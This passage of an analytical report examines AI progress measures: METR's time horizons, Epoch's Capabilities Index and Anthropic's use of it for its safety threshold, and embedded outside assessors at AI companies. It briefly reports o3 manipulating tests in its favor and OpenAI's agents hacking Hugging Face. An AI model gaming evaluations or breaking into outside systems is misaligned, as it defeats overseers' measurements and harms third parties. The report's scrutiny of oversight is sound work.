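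*BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes the method as expensive because every new benchmark needs its own study of how long people take. It proposes predicting human times from AI models' performance instead. This would be much cheaper, but human times estimated from AI results are a less independent measure of AI progress.

### Are all doublings equal?

The most thorough outside critique of METR's statistics concerns its formula's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced it with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, and fitted its shape to the data. Then they compared how well the two methods predicted results left out of the fitting.

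Their curve predicted those results better, and it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, so a small improvement can move a model's horizon across most of that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

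This may account for some of the faster growth since 2023. The first versions of GPT-4 are near the bottom of the flat range, at three or four minutes, and the leading models of early 2025 are above it. It can't explain the later growth from one hour to twelve. Nguyen and Fithian accept that the horizon has grown exponentially and present their work as an improvement to the method. They recommend publishing the fitted relationship between human time and difficulty alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks, because another flat or steep stretch could appear among those tasks.

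Kwa had already largely conceded the point. He wrote that a flexible curve would be better than METR's formula and recommended one for any large enough benchmark. METR had kept the simple formula because readers could understand it, because there were too few tasks to support a much more complex one, and because reproducing the analysis takes around 300,000 fits. METR researchers did try flexible curves, but they fitted a separate one for each model, which didn't improve the predictions.

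### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train a model on anything a program can check, so METR's tests cover the kind of work that current training improves most. Kwa acknowledges that it is hard to build automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, because the tasks would have to be more realistic than those AI companies use for training.

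Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend carries over to real work, but it is limited because even the messiest tasks in the study had automatic scoring. METR later found that performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

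METR also found exponential growth in fields outside software, but the length of the horizons varied widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on it. The method can also fail altogether. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between the price of a job and how often a model succeeded. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes, and Kwa still doesn't know why it was unrelated to success.

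In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how well AI handles tasks inside their own companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' 80% horizons with an extrapolation of METR's. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

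The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on Epoch's capability index into time horizons, not from METR's own measurements. The conversion adds a second source of error in a range where those measurements had already become unreliable. METR and the companies may also count human time differently. If the companies' figures refer to employees who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference METR reports between staff and contractors would explain part of the gap. That would still leave at least a sevenfold difference for OpenAI, so Naam's main point stands. The horizon on METR's tasks is a poor estimate of the length of task that people can safely hand over at work, and the error is probably large.

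### The trial with experienced developers

AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower in METR's 2025 trial, an earlier sign of this gap. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task.

The leading models at the time had horizons of about an hour, but they could save a programmer less time than many people would have expected. The horizon is based on how long tasks take contractors. If the developers were as much faster than contractors as METR's own staff had been, an hour-long task would take them between 3 and 12 minutes, and the AI would succeed at it only half the time. Real projects also have standards that no scoring program checks, and developers can lose more time reading and repairing the AI's work than it saved them.

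Kwa gives a general reason why a longer horizon doesn't bring a matching gain in productivity. A model that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. To estimate a speedup from a horizon, someone would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its work.

In the nine months after METR published its paper, the horizon grew about sixfold. Between the trial and its follow-up, the result changed from a slowdown to a speedup of perhaps 20% or more, which is a large change but far less than sixfold. METR has also started to estimate time savings from transcripts of developers' sessions with coding agents, a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

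## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its use in AI companies' risk decisions

METR could no longer rank the strongest models once they could do nearly all of its tasks. According to Epoch AI, ordinary benchmarks usually reach the same limit within one to three years. WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, is now so easy that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks, even though o3 is the better model. FrontierMath is too hard to distinguish between old models. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 can do much more.

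The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts all of these models on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

### How the index joins benchmarks

Exam boards often have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch borrowed their solution, item response theory, and treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark as an exam question:

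expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Steepness determines how fast scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that a model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near its level, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

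Nobody knows C, D or a in advance. A computer fits them for all models and benchmarks at once, looking for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Suppose that two models share only one benchmark:

| | Easy benchmark | Shared benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | no score |
| Model B | no score | 70% | 20% |

If a is 0.1 for all three benchmarks, A's 30% on the shared one puts it 8.5 points below that benchmark's difficulty, and B's 70% puts it 8.5 points above, so B is 17 points ahead of A. Based on the other two scores, the easy benchmark is 22 points below A and the hard one is 14 points above B. The formula then gives expected scores for the empty cells of 4% for A on the hard benchmark and 98% for B on the easy one.

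The 17-point gap depends on the assumed steepness. If a were 0.2 for the shared benchmark, the same scores would put B only 8.5 points ahead, and results from other models are needed to determine which value is right. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume the steady rise in capability they found.

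They also acknowledge that no single number can describe everything a model can do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch analyzed much the same data with another technique and found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

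The index agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon. Scores on the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This agreement is only limited confirmation of either measure, because both depend mostly on tasks that a program can score. If AI companies have become better at training models for such tasks in particular, both measures would show faster progress as a result.

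Putting models from different years on one scale also let Ho and colleagues revisit the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute, then attributed the remaining improvement in the best models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But the estimate is four- or fivefold with either of the first two generations and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and they couldn't explain the difference. Including statistical error, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

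### The switch to a Bayesian model

The 2025 method finds a single best capability value for each AI model. To show uncertainty, Ho and colleagues moved a model's capability away from that value until the overall fit became 5% worse. The resulting error bars don't correspond to any stated probability. Epoch switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents it as a better-justified way to estimate uncertainty and compare AI models directly.

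The new version uses the same formula but finds thousands of plausible combinations of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses. A model's ECI is its average capability across these combinations, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives less weight to results from noisier ones.

Epoch can find the probability that one model is better than another by counting how often it comes out ahead. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) had listed Astra and Opus 5.5 as tied for first place in the October 23 issue of Epoch's newsletter. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but that is enough to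 break a tie at the top. The ranking alone does not show that Opus 5.5 still has a 28% chance of being the stronger model.

The intervals are easy to misread. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every combination, so these two models have no uncertainty by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. Two recent models can have overlapping intervals even if one is almost certainly better, because much of the uncertainty may be about how far both are from the fixed points. The direct probability is a better guide for comparing two models.

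These probabilities also assume that the formula is right and that the scores reflect ability, so they don't cover the chance that a developer trained its model for the tests. The results also depend on small technical choices. The new statistical model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticized this choice two weeks after the switch. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken literally puts a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 46 points above. Epoch's requirement that a model have at least four scores between 10% and 90% limits this effect, but a model that qualifies keeps its extreme scores.

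### Looking for an acceleration

With a long, continuous scale, researchers can test whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best models over time, joined at a breakpoint chosen by computer. They counted a change as an acceleration if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

They first tested the method on simulated data. When they doubled the speed of progress, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When they kept the speed constant, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They therefore recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. On the real data, the method placed the breakpoint in April 2024, and the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just short of their cutoff.

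Epoch has also divided the record at September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It found that the top ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The ratio of these rates, 2.3, compares two kinds of model, so it isn't a correction of the earlier 1.95. Both results support the view that progress sped up in 2024, but they differ on the timing and size of the change.

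### Anthropic's use of the index

Anthropic had reason to want such a measurement because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes an AI R&D threshold for models that could compress two years of progress into one. A company can't easily test a model for this ability, but it can check whether its models are improving faster than before.

Anthropic adapted Epoch's code to build its own version of the index. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a page in a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and risks. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's numbers aren't comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic renamed its version the day after publishing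 the card in April 2026 to avoid confusion with the public index, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026).

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend, and it calculated the change in slope for more than one breakpoint. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. *Overview*, a summary from the same online notes, gives the same range.

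The ratios differ so much because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, which leaves little time and few models after the later break. Over such a short period, the release date alone can change the result. A gain of eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but if the company had announced the same model a month later, the rate would be 32. It's also unclear which date to use, since Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

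Two years of progress in one year would give a ratio of 2, which lies between Anthropic's two results. The index alone therefore couldn't show whether progress had reached that speed or what had caused any speedup.

Anthropic settled the question by looking at the cause of the gains, which it concluded were due to "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D." *Overview* describes these factors as advances by human researchers. If that is right, Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold, however steep the line was. The distinction is reasonable, because a new idea or a larger training run can make one model much better without making the next one arrive any sooner. But the index doesn't measure causes, so the outcome depended on Anthropic's account of its own research, which outsiders have to take largely on trust.

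Besides using the index, Anthropic gave the model AI research tasks, collected examples of where it fell short of the company's own researchers, and used results from outside testers. It also ran an informal, voluntary staff poll, which drew 130 responses. Respondents estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. METR has also assessed research speed at Anthropic.

A fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by less than four times, since research also needs compute for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain of around 40 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that a fourfold gain, if real, would speed up overall progress by about 1.75 times, which is close to the threshold. So how productivity gains are converted into progress matters at least as much as the choice of breakpoint, and nobody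 has good data on that conversion.

Anthropic wrote that it held its conclusion about the threshold "with less confidence than for any prior model." The lower confidence seems justified, since so much of the conclusion depended on judgment.

Anthropic's use of the method is better evidence of a tracker's influence than a citation, because Anthropic used it to answer a question in its own safety policy and published the result. But it isn't evidence that the result changed a decision. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and it stated that the Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this. A lower slope would probably have led Anthropic to the same conclusion with more confidence, while a higher one might have led to a longer explanation.

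### Later models

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 and used the index again. It fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

The Opus 4.7 result is only weak evidence for Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was a single jump. Mythos Preview had been in internal use for only about seven weeks, so it had little time to speed up work on Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also didn't beat Mythos Preview, and a model affects the slope only if it beats the previous best. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. A company that keeps its strongest model for selected partners while releasing weaker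 ones can therefore publish several system cards without adding anything to its measurement of acceleration.

Epoch faced a similar question in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public index, above both the previous record of 169 and the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues mentioned the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but cautioned that the score was "just one data point." The same caution applies to Anthropic's ratio of 4.3, which depends mainly on one model.

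### Google DeepMind's use of the method

Google DeepMind paid for the Rosetta Stone work, and two of its researchers, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, are among the paper's authors. Epoch has full rights to the public index, according to Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements*.

The method is useful to AI companies because it can place an unreleased model on the same scale as its competitors. Developers usually test such a model on private benchmarks and some of the benchmarks that rivals report, and the comparison works as long as the tests overlap enough. A company can also choose its own benchmarks or give more weight to those it trusts. Fitting the 2025 version of the method takes only a few seconds on a computer.

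Shah says the method supports decisions at the company, and he is in a position to know, so his statement is good evidence that the company uses it. But without a named decision or a published score, we cannot tell what the method changed.

Epoch has influenced both companies more through its method than through its published numbers. Anthropic's version of the index still relies on Epoch's data for most models, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Anthropic could probably have built something similar without Epoch, since item response theory is decades old and Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for classifying models under the EU AI Act combines benchmark scores in another way. Epoch's contribution was to collect the scores and publish working code.

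### Equal gaps and equal progress

Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves. The numbers 130 and 150 are arbitrary, like the number a temperature scale assigns to the freezing point of water. The choice of numbers does not affect a slope ratio, which stays the same when the whole scale is shifted or stretched evenly.

A more serious problem is that a point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch describes the scale as linear and explains that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This is true within the formula, because on a benchmark of a given steepness, a ten-point gain always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. IQ scores have a similar property, yet few people would conclude that going from 85 to 100 adds as much intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

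Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the unit used to measure it. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year multiplies the time horizon by about seven each year. Progress is then constant in index points, but in hours of human work each year's gain is about seven times the last. A policy that refers to "two years of progress" can't be applied without a unit, and the one the index provides is an assumption.

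Epoch replies that a linear index doesn't make everything else linear in index points, and that a change in slope still indicates faster or slower progress. This is a fair defense of using the index to notice change, but it doesn't help much with a threshold at exactly twice the old speed, because a modest nonlinearity in the scale could move the ratio of new speed to old from 1.9 to 2.1.

Scores can also change after publication. Epoch fits all models together, so new results for one model can slightly alter another's score, and Epoch may also revisit the two fixed points. This is an advantage for research, but a law or safety policy that set a cutoff in ECI points would have to specify which version of the index to use.

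### Which benchmarks, and whose scores

An index like this measures whatever its benchmarks have in common. Epoch aims for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues accept that the benchmarks it uses probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of the work people pay for. The weighting is also partly accidental, because splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make it count about twice as much. Using results on individual questions would avoid this, but those results are unpublished for many benchmarks.

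Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the separate indexes Epoch publishes for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, which show the effect of this choice. In one example, a model with a general score of 155 performs on mathematics benchmarks like a model with a general score of 160. At the current pace, five points is more than four months of progress. Epoch also reviews the quality of benchmarks. In October it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

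The index also doesn't show whether a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of employees.

Many of the scores come from the companies themselves, which can choose to publish flattering ones. Epoch acknowledges this problem and partly addresses it by running some benchmarks itself and taking other scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they favor the company. This reduces the bias for models that outsiders can test, but it works less well for models that a company keeps to itself or shares with a few partners.

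Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be larger than the index shows. Anyone who uses the index to estimate how far open models lag, for example to decide on export controls, should treat the result as a minimum.

Internal versions solve some of these problems and make others worse. Anthropic's private benchmarks are less likely to leak into other companies' training data, and it can write harder ones whenever it needs them. But Anthropic's researchers know those benchmarks and may improve whatever they measure, even unintentionally. Outsiders can't check for this because they don't have the questions or scores.

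Outside readers can't explain changes in the results either. The Mythos Preview card gives a slope of 15.7 points a year before the break at Opus 4.6, while the Opus 4.7 card gives 13.6 for the slope up to the same model. The reason may be simple, such as a different set of models or a different way of fitting the line. If these results came from the public index, a reader could download the data and find out, but only Anthropic and those it gives access to can check its own version.

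## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Until 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could check its private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That August, the company let METR's staff see the scores and much of the internal data on how it trains its models. They spent eleven weeks studying whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. The assessment brought METR unusually close to a company's own risk decisions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

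### From safety policies to tests before release

METR first influenced AI companies by proposing rules for them. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it published a description of "responsible scaling policies," in which a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards or a pause. Anthropic had adopted such a policy a week earlier and credited ARC Evals' framework with inspiring it. This is good evidence of influence because it comes from the company that made the decision. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with published safety policies also included Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR was still advising companies on these policies late that year, and it now reviews risk reports written under a kind of policy it helped invent.

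METR also tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these tests can be rushed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time to test o3 in April 2025 than it had for the earlier o1. METR found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor, and thought that more work would have raised o3's benchmark scores. It concluded that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself." OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In January 2025, METR had argued that a model can be dangerous before its public release because its developer may be using it internally.

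METR then began to assess whole companies instead of single models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both organizations revised their documents during the review. METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

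In the four-company pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participants also let METR read the raw text in which their internal models reason before answering. But METR needed the companies' approval to disclose what it learned, and a company could leave the pilot without public notice.

By then METR staff had also begun working inside the companies for short periods. That summer, two of them and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

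### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check that a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished products. Amodei considered this the key step toward verifying any promise to slow down, because outsiders can't see how fast a company is moving.

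Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving this access to a METR team. It gave six people company equipment and desks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

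Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as a substitute for full publication. Some safety-relevant information could help criminals or competitors, so evaluators see it and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

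OpenAI divided the work differently, through agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed scope. It announced the agreements in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists earlier tests of OpenAI's models for deception and sabotage. Transluce and Goodfire specialize in examining how models work and behave. All four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

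With four assessors, the public doesn't depend on one team's judgment, but a problem that no assessor's agreed scope covers may go unexamined. The company's right to ask an assessor to delay publishing findings could matter more than it appears to, because a finding about a model is most useful before the model's release, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

### How METR assessed Anthropic's research speed

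METR began its main investigation at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, and finished on October 29. It examined whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, which comes to roughly half a person-year in total.

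Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures for training compute, headcount and AI use. METR also held about fifteen interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked entirely from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

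METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Using these dates avoids the uncertainty over release dates in Anthropic's earlier measurement and lets METR include models that Anthropic never released.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. METR wrote that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

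On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analysis choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

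The best argument for giving outside assessors access is that it lets them study unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) The newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more likely, and outsiders could not have collected that evidence without access.

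### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

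Interviewees gave different accounts of the speedup. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

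Even so, the poll is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate in April that doubling the rate of progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity. If METR is right about the speedup and its cause, a much smaller gain nearly doubled it. If the staff exaggerated in the poll, the gain was smaller still and the April estimate was even further off.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further, such as shortages of computing power or data, and found none. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described significant "signs of life" in this area, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

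### Anthropic's public and private estimates

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa's account, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

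METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. The public report described this as below two, but METR thought "about two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but METR is right, because the uncertainty is many times larger than the 0.03 gap, and the wording did not tell readers how close the estimate was or that Anthropic itself thought it might be over the threshold. METR concluded that the public report overall understated the acceleration under way at the time.

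The factor of two matters because of the AI R&D threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but attributed the investigation to her colleagues, went further, reading the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed what it calls the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

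METR's own estimates show that whether a company has crossed the threshold can depend on whether the threshold counts all progress or only AI's contribution. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold of two. With the same 80% share, an overall figure of 1.3 gives 1.24 for AI alone, and an overall figure of 3 gives 2.6. A company that counts only AI's contribution could therefore report that it is below the threshold while its models improve twice as fast as before, and critics who count all progress could use the same data to report that it has crossed the threshold.

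### What readers have to take on trust

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had a broad right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

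Readers can still examine the analysis of the capabilities index, see how the answer changes with the assumptions, and compare the trend with Epoch's public index. But the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Readers also can't check most of the search for bottlenecks because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that analysis. No one can tell from METR's conclusions whether a document that Anthropic declined to provide would have changed them.

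METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers have to trust how METR weighed conflicting evidence, whereas if the missing evidence were one decisive number, they would only have to trust that METR had copied it correctly. METR conceded that readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

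Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against this kind of dependence. Cotra accepted that outside scientists have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but she thought they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view on difficult questions, because otherwise nobody can tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She acknowledged that redactions would make full transparency impossible. By her standard, the November assessment was less transparent than the earlier investigation at OpenAI, where she was one of the two METR researchers. OpenAI had redacted little that mattered to that investigation's conclusions, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

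Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it.

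The reason for the redactions is plausible, and it fits Amodei's call for a slowdown. Competitors might be able to use the best evidence of why a company is speeding up to speed up themselves. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement carries some weight because he has seen the evidence. But his company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a lower estimate, because a higher one could bring further duties under its own policy.

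More people could still be shown the evidence. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's judgment without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

### Staff, authority and the case for access

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded to Amodei's essay within days in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), and answered the title's question with "No." METR had about 35 employees, few of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands of staff and millions of users. Gyges doubted that METR could record what Anthropic was doing, let alone check it. METR also had no power that Anthropic couldn't take away, and its staff would know that the company could shut them out if they caused trouble. Gyges thought Anthropic could at least have signed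 a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers. Gyges considered METR's personal ties to the company the most serious problem, and raised a separate objection about its finances.

The objection about staff is strong against the job Amodei described, because six people can't verify safety practices, report incidents and assess training across a company of that size. It is weaker against the work METR did, which took half a person-year and covered two questions. More staff wouldn't have helped with the main weaknesses of that work, because Anthropic controlled which requests it granted and what METR could publish.

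METR's November reports also partly address the concern about authority. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the six staff members' access, METR published a finding that the company had understated its acceleration. An evaluator afraid of losing its place could have left that out. But one critical finding doesn't show what METR would do if a report threatened a major release, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

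Amodei and METR make slightly different cases for access. Amodei emphasizes verifying what companies promise. METR's Cotra considers most of the companies' current safety claims too vague to verify, and wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about risk. Publishing that evidence would allow competing companies to learn from one another, which is socially and legally difficult in private, and allow scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, to join the discussion. Redactions reduce both benefits. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, added that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

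### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners in its October announcement. The table compares METR's position with that of examiners at a large American national bank.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
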